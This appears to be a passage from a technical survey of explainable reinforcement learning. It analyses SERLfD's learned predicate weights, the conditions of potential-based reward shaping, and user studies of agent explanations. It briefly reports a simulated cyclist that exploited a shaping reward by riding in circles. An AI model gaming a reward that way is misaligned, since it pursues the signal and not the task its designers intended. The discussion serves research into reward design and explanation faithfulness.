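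The colour weights still give the failed step a D of 0.71, when it should be below 0.5. Lowering the location weight from 0.1 to −0.1 would reduce the total loss further, from 1.32 to 1.09. The published equations allow negative weights. A strongly negative weight would mean that failure is more likely when the predicate is true, so a reader who treats the weights as a scale from irrelevant to relevant would misread it.

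The example also keeps the weights fixed, whereas SE-Net recalculates them in every state. The score can therefore change even when no predicate does. This lets the shaped reward guide the robot while it is still moving towards the block. It also makes it harder to trace a reward to a particular predicate, and more than one set of weights can produce the same score.

Each step is also labeled a success or failure according to the outcome of the whole attempt. If the robot pushes the block correctly into the yellow region and then knocks the ring off the table, the correct push goes into the failed data. The network can still learn that such pushes help if they are much more common in successful attempts. But early in training, when the robot often gets one object right and the other wrong, the labels are a poor guide to the value of individual steps.

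### The training loop

SE-Net and the agent train together, because the agent's attempts supply the data for SE-Net and SE-Net's weights help the agent learn. The procedure has two preparatory steps and a loop:

1. The system copies the demonstrations into a success buffer and into the agent's *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that the agent reuses for learning. The agent then trains briefly on the demonstrations.
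2. The robot makes some attempts with random actions. All of these go into the replay buffer, and each also goes into the success or failure buffer according to its outcome.
3. SE-Net trains on a sample of steps from the success and failure buffers, using the cross-entropy loss.
4. The agent trains on a sample from its replay buffer. For each sampled step, SE-Net calculates the weights afresh, and the system uses them to extend the agent's input, its reward or both.
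5. The agent makes a new attempt, which goes into the replay buffer and into the success or failure buffer. The loop returns to step 3.

Random movement will rarely put the block neatly into the wrong region, so the first failures probably resemble the last row of the table. More informative failures become likely once the agent can push objects well but does not yet know where they belong. The demonstrations help because they teach the robot to push before it has worked out the goal.

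The agent can use the weights in two ways. The first is as an *added reward*, where the change in score gives the agent feedback on steps that the task itself does not reward. This affects the agent only during training, so deleting SE-Net afterwards would not change the robot's behavior.

When the weights are an *added policy input*, the policy network receives them along with the original state and the predicates' truth values. SE-Net calculates the weights from the state, so they contain no new information, but they can help the network focus on the part of the state that matters. A change in the weights can change the robot's next action, though the network could learn to ignore them. Zha and colleagues test each use separately and both together, and they give the predicates' truth values to every agent, including those without SE-Net.

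In the published pictures, Zha and colleagues divide each SE-Net weight by the sum of all the weights over the trajectory. The pictures therefore show which predicates are relatively important within one trajectory, but not how large the scores or the added rewards are.

### When the task reward reveals the outcome

The example set the task reward to zero, but SERLfD's discriminator includes that reward in r̂, which can make the classification easy for reasons unrelated to the predicates. In the block-pushing task, placing one object correctly earns a reward of 25. With that reward and a change in score of 1.8, D differs from 1 by about a trillionth. Almost any reasonable weights would give the same answer, so a low loss on successful steps is not evidence that the network has found the right predicates.

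The reward also affects how much the network learns from each step. The slope of the loss with respect to r̂ is −(1 − D) for a successful step and D for a failed one. When the robot puts the block in the yellow region during a successful attempt, D is close to 1, so the slope is almost zero and the step barely changes the weights. If the robot makes the same push but later knocks the ring off the table, the step counts as a failure, and the slope is near its maximum because D is still close to 1. Training then reduces the change in score for that push, which tends to lower the weight on block_at_yellow. As printed, the equations can therefore penalise the correct predicate when an attempt partly succeeds before failing.

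Other failures have the opposite effect. If the block enters L1 while L1 is blue, the task reward is probably zero, and training lowers the weight on block_at_L1. The result depends on how often each kind of failure occurs. Zha and colleagues' trained agents mostly ranked colours above places, so the method evidently found a usable signal. That signal may have come from this second kind of failure, from steps without any task reward, or from reward scaling that the paper does not describe.

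The problem differs between tasks. In the hardest robot task, only a completed attempt earns a reward, so partial progress in a failed attempt cannot cause the same problem. But the 50-point reward arrives as soon as the object reaches the correct region, which is also when the predicate for the correct colour becomes true. The network therefore learns almost nothing from the most informative step in a successful attempt. In *Pac-Man*, completing the task earns only 1 point. With no change in score and π(a|s) at 0.5, that reward raises D from 0.67 to 0.84, so the predicates can still have a substantial effect on D.

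A simple alternative would be to leave the task reward out of the discriminator and use only h(s′) − h(s). The agent would still receive the task reward, but the discriminator would have to rely more on the predicate scores to separate successes from failures. Zha and colleagues do not test this version.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Adding rewards to speed up learning can change what the agent learns to do. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

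A simplified version of the problem shows why. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every ordinary move, and a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. The agent then gains 2 points by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back, so it gains 1 point per round trip. If it doesn't discount later rewards, it can collect more by going back and forth forever than by reaching a goal worth 100 points.

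The solution is to take the 3 points back when the agent retreats. A designer can do this systematically by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adding

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. In the simplified problem, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal. A forward move still earns 2, but a move back now costs 4, so a round trip loses 2 points, exactly as it did without shaping.

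Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may change that policy. Zha and colleagues cite the theorem as the basis for adding differences in score.

The core of the proof is a cancellation. Over an attempt with N steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

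shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. If the task continues forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. Shaping then lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions' ranking stays the same.

Using V* as the potential does not guarantee fast learning, though it seems the best choice because it gives each optimal action an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action a negative one. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V* to guide an agent across a 25 × 25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its Q values started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or −1. Starting at 1 made unexplored actions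 look better than optimal ones, so the agent had to try them all. When the values started at −1, the agent could settle on a poor action that looked better than the untested alternatives.

### Does the theorem apply to SERLfD?

SERLfD uses h(s) as the potential. SE-Net calculates the weights from the state, so h is a function of the state, as the theorem requires. The theorem's guarantee also depends on the discount factor, the potential at the end of an attempt, and how the potential changes during training.

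#### The discount factor

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the γ in the shaping term must equal the agent's discount factor. Zha and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term but discount the agent's rewards by 0.99.

Suppose a robot can stay in one state forever, and its score is −0.9 at the start and 0.9 after one push. With a discount factor of 0.99 in both the shaping formula and the return, the push earns a shaping reward of 1.791 and each later step in the second state earns −0.009, for a discounted total of 0.9. A robot that never leaves the starting state earns a shaping reward of 0.009 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting, so shaping favors neither choice.

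With 1 in the shaping term, the robot earns 1.8 for the push and loses nothing by staying, so it keeps an advantage of 1.8 whether or not the push was useful. This is small compared with the rewards of 25 and 50 in the block-pushing task, but it would matter in *Pac-Man*, where success earns 1 point. The size of the effect depends on the raw scores, which the normalised pictures do not show.

#### The end of an attempt

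A robot's task eventually ends, so the last potential in the cancellation can matter. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping, and a previous potential of zero, it receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. It therefore prefers the first for any γ above about 0.1.

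To prevent this, the potential must be zero in the state where an attempt ends. Grześ shows that this also applies to attempts that stop at a time limit. The same state can have its usual potential in another attempt that continues past it.

Zha and colleagues give no special rule for scoring the last state of an attempt. If that state keeps its ordinary score, the agent receives a bonus for ending in a state that SE-Net rates highly. This is harmless if SE-Net has learned the task correctly. But with the location weights from the worked example, the agent would keep a bonus of 1.6 after an attempt that ended with the block in L1 while L1 was blue.

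Simply setting the final score to zero would cause a problem for the discriminator. A successful attempt ends when the last object reaches its proper region, and a zero would remove the change in predicates that distinguishes this step. The final score should therefore be zero when r̂ is used as the agent's reward but keep its actual value when r̂ is used in the discriminator. SERLfD's published equations use the same shaped reward for both.

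A final score of zero could also mislead the agent early in training. If all the predicates are false and their weights are positive, the score is negative, for example −0.9. Any step that ends the attempt then earns a shaping reward of 0 − (−0.9) = 0.9, even if the robot has just knocked the block off the table. This reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because every attempt from the same starting state receives the same total from shaping, but it can still draw an inexperienced agent towards ending the attempt. Müller and Kudenko analyse this side effect for potentials of the wrong size.

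#### A potential that changes during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, whereas SE-Net changes throughout training. Devlin and Kudenko extend the proof to potentials that change with time. The shaping reward must use the potential that each state had when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

where t and t′ are the times of arrival. The intermediate potentials then still cancel. The potential does not even have to settle down for the optimal policy to stay the same.

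SERLfD takes old steps from the replay buffer and recalculates both scores with the latest version of SE-Net instead of using the potentials from the time of the visit, so Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not directly cover it. But both scores come from the same version of the network, so the original theorem would apply to that version if the discount factor and the final potential were right. When SE-Net changes, the ideal Q values in a given state all shift by the same amount, which leaves the best action unchanged. The agent's estimates take time to catch up, however, and may temporarily favour the wrong action if they adjust faster for some actions than for others.

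These conditions don't affect the version of SERLfD that uses the weights only as policy input, because it leaves the task reward unchanged. But its policy has to adapt to changing input, since each update to SE-Net can change the weights for the same arrangement of block, ring and colours.

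## Do these explanations help the agent that makes them, or the people who read them?

SERLfD falls outside the guarantees of reward shaping in several respects, but it might still help an agent learn better. Zha and colleagues tested whether it does on three simulated robot-arm tasks and on *Pac-Man*.

| Task | Demonstrations | Average steps per demonstration | Predicates | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
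| Push a block and a ring, colours fixed | 8 | 17 | 6 | For progress and completion |
| Push a block and a ring, colours swapped at random | 15 | 19 | 10 | For progress and completion |
| Push a block or a cylinder, sometimes after removing its cover | 16 | 5 | 20 | For completion only |
| *Pac-Man* | 5 | 18 | 2 | For completion only |

### Results for the robot and *Pac-Man*

The robot learned with TD3 or soft actor-critic, and the *Pac-Man* agent with a related algorithm called soft Q-learning. As a baseline, Zha and colleagues ran each algorithm without SE-Net. They then added SE-Net and used its weights as extra policy input, an added reward, or both. On the robot tasks, they also ran an imitation learner based on Fu and colleagues' method, which copies the demonstrator and ignores the task reward.

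The agents that received the weights as input learned more steadily than the baselines and reached higher scores sooner, whether or not they also received the added reward. The version with only the added reward did less well. Zha and colleagues think the input works better because it gives the policy more detail, with one number for each predicate. The mismatched discount factor and the missing rule for the end of an attempt may also have made the added reward less effective, but Zha and colleagues did not test a corrected version.

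On the task with fixed colours, SE-Net improved TD3 but made little difference to soft actor-critic. Zha and colleagues count the TD3 result in the method's favour, and attribute the soft actor-critic result to the task being easy and to the algorithm's tendency to try varied actions. But they designed this task to have very little ambiguity. If SE-Net helps even there, some of its benefit must come from something other than resolving ambiguity. For example, the weights might indicate which half of the task remains.

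All the agents received the predicates' truth values, so those alone cannot explain the improvement. But the agents with SE-Net also had a second network and extra inputs. Zha and colleagues did not test whether the content of the weights matters. They could have shuffled the weights among the predicates at every step and trained the policy on the result. If the robot still learned faster than the baseline, the correct weights could not be the reason.

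They ran each method three times, and the scores vary a lot between runs. In an appendix, they attribute most of the variation to unstable training in the weaker versions. They also plot the highest and lowest scores for each method, and conclude that the two versions with weights as input are consistently ahead. This is a fair reply, since unstable training is itself a fault, but three runs are very few. If two methods were equally good, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs of the first beat all three runs of the second. The similar pattern across tasks and algorithms is therefore better evidence than any single comparison.

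### What the weights looked like

Zha and colleagues also inspected the weights by colouring each one from white to red beside an image of the scene. Besides the preference for colours over places in the block-and-ring task, they found sensible weights in the hardest task, where predicates naming the correct destination had high weights in two attempts. These were is_cube_pushedTo_blue in an attempt with a block and is_cylinder_pushedTo_yellow in an attempt with a cylinder.

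The *Pac-Man* weights changed with the ghost's position. For the first 14 steps, ghost_nearby often had the higher weight. The weight on eat_capsule, the predicate for having eaten the power pellet, fell as the ghost moved away and rose from step 14 to step 19 as the ghost came closer. Pac-Man ate the pellet at step 38, after the ghost had approached again. This fits the better strategy of waiting for the ghost. But the weight on eat_capsule had already been high about 20 steps earlier, so a viewer could not have used it to predict the next move.

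Late in one attempt, the soft actor-critic agent ranked ring_at_L1 above ring_at_blue, while the TD3 agent still favoured ring_at_blue. Both agents completed the task, so we can't tell from their success which weighting was right.

The researchers looked at these pictures already knowing which predicates should matter. The pictures also show only a few attempts, and Zha and colleagues do not count how often the right predicate ranked highest.

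### Agents that learn from better and worse explanations

A more direct test is to change the explanations and measure the effect on learning. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) did this in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, with agents that had to find the odd one out among four objects. The objects varied in colour, texture, position, and either shape or size. During training, a program supplied short sentences that described the object in front of the agent or named the features that made its choice right or wrong. The agent had to predict these sentences as a side task but did not need them after training.

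Agents with this side task learned to solve the puzzles over 90 per cent of the time, in both a flat world and a three-dimensional one. Agents without it learned part of the flat version and stayed near chance in the three-dimensional one.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested less relevant sentences. Agents learned much more slowly when the sentences matched the objects in the room but did not depend on what the agent was doing. Sentences drawn at random from all possible rooms were no better than none. In a harder version, the agent could change an object's colour, shape or texture and had to experiment to find out which feature earned the reward. Agents learned this version only if the sentences depended on their behaviour. The benefit therefore depends on the content of the explanations, and adding a prediction task with meaningless content is not enough.

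Another of their experiments closely resembles the problem of colours and places. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the same reward by following any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to follow colour, the easiest feature to learn. When the training explanations mentioned only shape, or only texture, agents followed that feature in more than 85 per cent of cases.

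SERLfD's best results came from using the weights as input, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' agents did not benefit from explanations as input. Having the agents predict the same sentences they received as input even made learning worse, presumably because an agent could copy each sentence without learning anything about the task. SE-Net computes its weights from the state and remains available after training, while the sentences came from a program that had access to the rule. Lampinen and colleagues therefore tested what correct explanations can do for an agent, but not whether an agent can find them for itself.

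They also found no benefit in easy puzzles where only position and colour mattered. Similarly, SE-Net had only a small effect on soft actor-critic in the simplest robot task.

### Explanations passed from one agent to another

In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) studied agents that pass explanations to other agents. Their agent combines a neural network with a small memory for states that the network evaluates badly. After training, the agent makes one more attempt at the task and lists the memories that contributed more than half of its value estimate at some point. Each entry contains a state, the action taken and the expected return. A new agent can then take the listed action whenever it comes close to a listed state.

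In two grid worlds, new agents given an explanatory list from a fully trained agent solved the task in about 250 episodes, much sooner than agents without one. Lists from half-trained agents also helped new agents learn quickly at first, but usually lowered their final performance.

Blakeman and Mareschal compared these lists with "shuffled" explanations. To make these, they picked the same number of memories at random from the same attempt, without mixing up states and actions. The random lists worked almost as well as the selected ones in the grid worlds, but they worked much worse in a task where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Blakeman and Mareschal suggest that a few random memories cover too little of the car's larger range of positions and speeds.

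Their lists are closer to a partial solution than to a set of reasons. Each entry gives the action to take in a certain place and how well things should go from there, but not which fact about the place makes the action good. This probably explains why even a random selection helped.

### Later tests with language models

Language models can use explanations in a prompt without further training, which makes it easier to test whether explanations help them. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested four models on six benchmarks. Each prompt included six solved examples, either with or without explanations.

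Explanations from a separate model often helped. With explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini, average accuracy rose from 67 to 92 per cent on logical expressions and from 59 to 81 per cent on detecting sarcasm. The models' own explanations were less useful, raising average accuracy on two benchmarks and lowering it on the other four.

Dhaini and colleagues also attached explanations to the wrong examples from the same benchmark. Average accuracy was then 4 to 10 percentage points lower than with matching explanations that had scored well for faithfulness, so the content of the explanations mattered, as it had in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues. But the loss varied, and on the sarcasm benchmark the models did slightly better when their own explanations were mixed up.

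In some settings, content seems to matter even less. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language-model agent has records of earlier attempts in its prompt. The researchers kept the first and last actions of each record and shuffled the rest. In one shuffled record, the agent selects a potato twice in a row and later moves it without selecting it again. Such records no longer form a sensible plan, yet they helped about as much as the originals. The researchers conclude that the model benefits from a record's surface form, not its causal content. The records contain actions but no stated reasons, so the result does not carry over directly to explanations, but it does show why a gain in performance needs a control with scrambled content.

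### Do people perform better with explanations?

Zha and colleagues did not test whether people benefit from reading SE-Net's weights. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) tested a related method on both agents and people. They were inspired by the protégé effect, the finding that students learn material better by explaining it to someone else.

Das and colleagues' system learns to match moves in a game with explanations made from concepts. In *Connect 4*, for example, it might explain a move as holding the centre and creating three in a row. The agent earns extra reward for moves that match such a concept. With this reward, it needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach a similar win rate in *Connect 4*. In *Lunar Lander*, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft, it learned about as well as an agent with an existing expert-written reward. This is roughly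 what one would expect, because the *Lunar Lander* concepts came from that same reward function.

Seventy-five people played *Connect 4* in the user studies, and 105 played *Lunar Lander*. Each person played three scored games, watched or played with a trained agent, and then played three more. In *Connect 4*, people who saw the concept explanations improved significantly more than those who saw the agent's next move alone, the estimated values of its possible moves, or no explanation.

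The same kind of explanation was not enough in *Lunar Lander*, where the agent acts so often that "reduces speed" applies at nearly every step. Das and colleagues therefore removed concepts that were not urgent and merged repeated ones. The resulting explanations described, for example, alternating the left and right engines for four steps to reduce tilt. Only the version with both changes led to significantly more improvement than no explanation. People also improved more with this version than with the full explanations, even though it left out some of the true reasons.

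Das and colleagues measured people's average reward per action, with the same reward functions used to train the agents. In *Connect 4*, this function rewards individual concepts, including some that the explanations mention by name. A person who has read that the centre is valuable can therefore gain points by playing there, even without winning more games. The study measured how well people played, not whether they understood the agent.

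### Can people predict what the agent will do?

An earlier study, *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2017), had people predict an agent's behaviour in a version of *Lunar Lander* with three possible landing sites. In its method, Instruction-based Behavior Explanation, the agent reuses the instructions it received during training to describe what it is about to do.

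During training, the agent receives instructions to fall left, right or straight down. The method assumes that the agent followed these instructions more often in its high-scoring attempts. The method sorts the spacecraft's movements in those attempts into eight groups and labels each group with the average instruction that accompanied it. To explain a new situation, it simulates the next 60 steps with the agent's policy and shows the label of the group that best matches the simulated movements.

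Nine students watched the first 20 frames of 20 landings and guessed where the spacecraft would come down. Five of them also saw the explanations. The groups differed significantly in two landings. In one, the spacecraft suddenly veered right, and the students with explanations predicted this better. In the other, they did worse because the explanation pointed to the centre while the spacecraft drifted gently left. Most of the eight labels described movements to the right, so the method had few ways to express a gentle drift to the left.

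With 20 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level, about one would be significant by chance, so the study is weak evidence that the explanations help or harm overall. The misleading case still shows that an explanation can go wrong in its wording alone, since the method used the agent's real policy and the game's exact physics to work out what would happen.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a more demanding test. For questions about why a task did not happen, users saw a map with a failed task and an explanation of which conditions the agents had violated, then had to predict the agents' behaviour on a second map. Users with these explanations answered significantly more questions correctly than users with a baseline method, on both this type of question and the study's two other types. The researchers think it helped that the explanations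 included uncertain conditions as well as certain ones.

### Can people find out what went wrong?

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked 70 people to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. The researchers had caused each failure by removing, moving or blocking an object, so they knew the right answer. All participants saw a video and four snapshots. A randomly chosen group of 37 also saw, for each snapshot, a generated image of what the world should have looked like for the robot to act correctly. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four things that could have happened to it, so they had a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both correctly.

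The people with the extra images identified the causes significantly better and reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. Singh and colleagues produced the images with a network that learns how the world changes and runs those changes backwards. Because the network trained only in the undisturbed kitchen, the images may have shown people the normal kitchen and let them spot the difference, without representing what the robot's policy relied on.

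An explanation system can also leave the reasoning to the user. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search for video clips of an agent by choosing predicates from menus. In a driving simulation, for example, a user can ask for clips that start with the car in lane 1 behind another vehicle and end in lane 4. Free-form requests had proved too vague in pilot studies. One participant asked to see how "the Frog takes time before jumping on a log", which is hard for a program to turn into a search. With the menus, people without technical training could write and understand queries. In a second study, people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faulty behaviour with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary of clips.

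Amitai and colleagues use predicates to describe what happened, without claiming to explain why. For the block-pushing robot, a user could ask for clips of attempts that end with the block at L2 while L2 is blue. A few such clips would make the user suspect that the robot is guided by location rather than color, even if one might conclude otherwise from its utility weights.

### Why usefulness does not establish faithfulness

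An explanation can help an agent without describing how that agent decides. Lampinen and colleagues based their explanations on the rules of the puzzle, not on the agent's internal workings. When the explanations named only one feature, the agents usually learned to follow it, so the explanations changed the behaviour they were supposed to explain. In the remaining cases (up to 15 per cent), the agents chose a different object, even though their training explanations had never named any other feature as the reason.

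SERLfD's policy network receives the utility weights as an unlabelled list of numbers. If the weights for block_at_yellow and block_at_L1 were always swapped, the robot would learn just as well, because a network can adapt to any fixed order. But a person reading the labels would think the robot was following places when it was following colours.

The explanations that helped people play *Connect 4* have a similar limitation. The system of Das and colleagues uses the board before and after a move to find the concepts that fit, without examining the agent's network. If another agent made the same move for a different reason, or at random, the explanation would be the same, though it could still help people learn *Connect 4*.

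Dhaini and colleagues directly measured the link between usefulness and faithfulness. They scored the language models' own explanations with two automatic tests of faithfulness and put the highest-scoring ones in the prompts. This raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on average compared with choosing explanations at random. The lowest-scoring explanations reduced accuracy by about four points, but on the sarcasm benchmark, those that scored lowest on one of the tests raised it by 11 points. The two tests also gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations, so it is unclear how well either measures faithfulness.

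Dhaini and colleagues chose examples that the models had got wrong, then had each model write a new explanation for the correct answer. Such an explanation cannot describe how the model reached its original answer, because that answer was different, but it can still help the model with the next question.

Correct predictions by users are better evidence, but only if the test includes situations where different reasons lead to different actions. If a robot has learned to go by place but reports that it goes mainly by colour, a person who trusts the report will still predict correctly where the block goes, as long as the colours never swap places. If they swap at random, about half of the predictions will be wrong.

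## What other explanations can be drawn from successes and failures?

SERLfD compares attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed and returns a number for each predicate. Other methods use the same kind of evidence but compare different things: a failed action with cases where it works, an action with its alternatives, good strategies with bad ones, or the steps of an episode with each other. These methods are post-hoc, so they don't influence how the agent learns. Some explain a sequence of actions, but Saulières found only 13 such works among more than 250.

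### Why an action would fail

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past a skull to reach a key. A trained agent jumps over the skull, and someone watching might ask why it doesn't walk left. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni et al., 2020) answers such questions using predicates that the user supplies. The user proposes an alternative sequence of actions, and the system runs it in a simulator until an action fails. It then looks for a precondition of that action that was not met. Here, the answer is that moving left requires skull_not_on_left.

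The search has four steps:

1. The system lists every predicate that was false when the action failed. These are the candidates.
2. It takes random walks from states in the agent's plan or the user's alternative, which produces a sample of nearby states.
3. It tries the action in each sampled state. If the action works, the system crosses out every candidate that is false there, because the action evidently doesn't need it.
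4. When it has used up its budget of samples, it returns one of the remaining candidates. If none remain, it reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

Suppose a player in the puzzle game *Sokoban* must turn on a switch before pushing a box. A push fails while switch_on, box_at_target and next_to_wall are all false, so any of the three could be the missing precondition. If the push then works in a state sampled from the simulator where the switch is on and the other two predicates are still false, only switch_on remains. Sampled states where the push fails don't eliminate any candidates, since the push could have failed there for another reason.

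Unlike SERLfD's report, this search can reveal that a predicate is missing from the vocabulary, but only if it eliminates every candidate. An irrelevant predicate that happens to be true in all the sampled successes will remain, and the system may return it as the reason.

Predicate classifiers also make mistakes, so the full method keeps a probability for each candidate instead of crossing it out after one contrary observation. If a predicate c is a precondition, it must be true whenever the action works. If it isn't, the method assumes that c is true in those states as often as in any others, which is a fraction p(c) of the time. When the action works in a state where c is true, the probability that c is a precondition therefore rises from q to

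q / (q + p(c)(1 − q))

This version of the formula ignores classifier errors. Starting from q = 0.5, ten such observations raise the probability to 0.999 if c is true in half of all states, but only to 0.53 if c is true in 99 per cent of them. In one of the four *Montezuma's Revenge* questions that Sreedharan and colleagues tested, the correct precondition was so common that its probability reached only 0.51. The system still chose it because it had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples. It also found the correct answer in every other test.

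If the user's alternative would work but cost more than the agent's plan, the system estimates the lowest cost of an action when certain predicates are true. For a modified *Montezuma's Revenge* with an attack action, it could explain that attacking costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left, whereas the agent's whole plan costs 20.

Without a failure, this method cannot determine which predicates to consider. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns preconditions from images. In an experiment without negative examples, its learned model fitted every transition in the data but also allowed many actions that nobody had observed in those states. The paper's negative examples were combinations of state and action missing from the data, and an action can be missing because nobody tried it. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by trying the action in a simulator.

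### Do people find preconditions useful?

Sreedharan and colleagues ran two user studies with graduate students. In the first, students compared an explanation that named the missing precondition with a shorter one that only said which action had failed and where. Of 20 responses, 19 favoured the explanation with the precondition. In the second, which covered questions about cost, 16 of 20 responses favoured the explanation with predicates over a plain list of what each action cost. Students gave their preferred explanations only moderate ratings for completeness, averaging 3.47 and 3.21 out of 5.

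In the second study, students played the *Sokoban* game with the switch. Whenever they tried an action that wasn't possible yet, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group saw the missing precondition, and the other saw a saliency map showing which parts of the image an AI player would focus on.

| Explanation | Players | Average time to finish | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
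| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.78 seconds | 35.87 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.24 seconds | 52.64 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The saliency maps always highlighted the switch, but they couldn't show players that it had to be on. The researchers excluded 12 of the 60 responses because those players did not report looking at the explanation. This may have made the groups less comparable, since players had already been assigned to a group when they decided whether to look.

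The study shows that a predicate can teach people a rule of the game much faster than a highlighted image can. Like the *Connect 4* study by Das and colleagues, it doesn't show that people understood an agent, because the switch has to be on no matter who is playing.

### How much a past action mattered

Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023), in *Predicate-based explanation of Reinforcement Learning*, start from something that has already happened, such as an agent falling into a hole, and ask which of its actions mattered most. Their method is called History eXplanation based on Predicates (HXP). The user chooses a predicate d that is true at the end of a trajectory, and HXP scores each action along the way:

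importance of a in s = u(s,a) − average of u(s,a′) over the other available actions a′

Here u(s,a) is the probability that d will be true if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy for k steps. By default, k is the length of the trajectory. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the action made d more likely than the alternatives would have on average.

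Saulières and colleagues test HXP on *Frozen Lake*, where an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.6 and slips to either side with probability 0.2 each. Suppose there is a hole immediately to its left and the agent will be safe after this move if it doesn't fall in now. If d is "the agent is in a hole", the scores are:

| Action | Probability of falling in | Average for the other actions | Importance |
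|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| Up | 0.2 | 0.267 | −0.067 |
| Down | 0.2 | 0.267 | −0.067 |
| Right | 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 |

In the published example, the agent makes five moves, with scores of −0.323, 0.315, −0.262, −0.294 and −0.119. The second move is directed at a hole and has at least a 60 per cent chance of ending there. Since its score is only 0.315, the alternatives must lead to a hole at least about 29 per cent of the time, so the agent is in danger whatever it does.

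The agent must have survived the second move, because it made three more. HXP analyses trajectories in which d is true at the end, so the fall came on the fifth move. That move's negative score means it was safer than the average alternative, so the agent was unlucky to fall. HXP therefore identifies the action that most increased the risk, which may not be the one that led to the fall.

The scores also depend on how well the agent plays afterwards. If an excellent *Connect 4* player could still win after any of its possible moves, every move would score zero for the predicate "the player wins". The agent's actual move may have been part of a careful plan, but HXP would not show this.

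### Why long trajectories are hard to score

To calculate u exactly, HXP has to go through everything that could happen over the next k steps. In *Connect 4*, the opponent can have up to seven replies to each move, so five rounds can produce up to 16,807 sequences and 12 rounds almost 14 billion. A program can merge sequences that lead to the same position, but this doesn't help enough in large problems.

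Saulières and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #W[1]-hard when the number of steps k is the parameter. Under standard complexity assumptions, no algorithm can solve it in time of the form f(k) times a polynomial in the problem size, so the difficulty isn't specific to their program.

One solution is to explore all possibilities for the first few steps and then assume that the most likely event happens at each later step. For five-step trajectories in *Connect 4*, the most extreme version of this shortcut reduced the average calculation time from 21.51 to 0.33 seconds. Averaged over all versions, the shortcut chose the same most important action as the exact method in 76 per cent of *Connect 4* trajectories and 87 per cent of those in *Frozen Lake*. The comparison used only trajectories short enough to calculate exactly, so it doesn't measure the shortcut's accuracy on the long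 ones it is meant for.

### Working backwards

*Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) avoids long calculations by changing the predicate while going back through the trajectory. In its example, Bob works, shops, watches TV, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads, and the aim is to explain why he isn't hungry at the end of the day.

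1. The method scores only the last four actions and finds that eating mattered most.
2. It looks at the state just before Bob ate and identifies the features that made this state a good starting point. He was hungry and his fridge was full.
3. "Bob is hungry and his fridge is full" becomes the new predicate d.
4. The method scores the four actions before the meal and finds that shopping did most to make the new predicate true.

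The explanation is that Bob isn't hungry because he went shopping and then ate.

To find the new predicate in step 2, the method starts with the complete description of the state and tries removing one feature at a time. It removes a feature if, among all states that share the remaining features, at least a fraction δ offer at least as good a chance of reaching the old predicate as the original state did. With δ = 1, every such state must meet this condition, which often leads to very specific predicates. A lower δ permits some exceptions, so the method can remove more features.

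The number of steps in each calculation is now fixed, so the total time grows only in proportion to the trajectory's length. Finding the new predicates can still be very slow if states have many features. In the experiments, Saulières and colleagues therefore estimated the fraction from only ten sampled states at a time. With this shortcut, explaining a 12-step trajectory took 2 to 13 seconds in *Frozen Lake*, *Connect 4* and a drone task.

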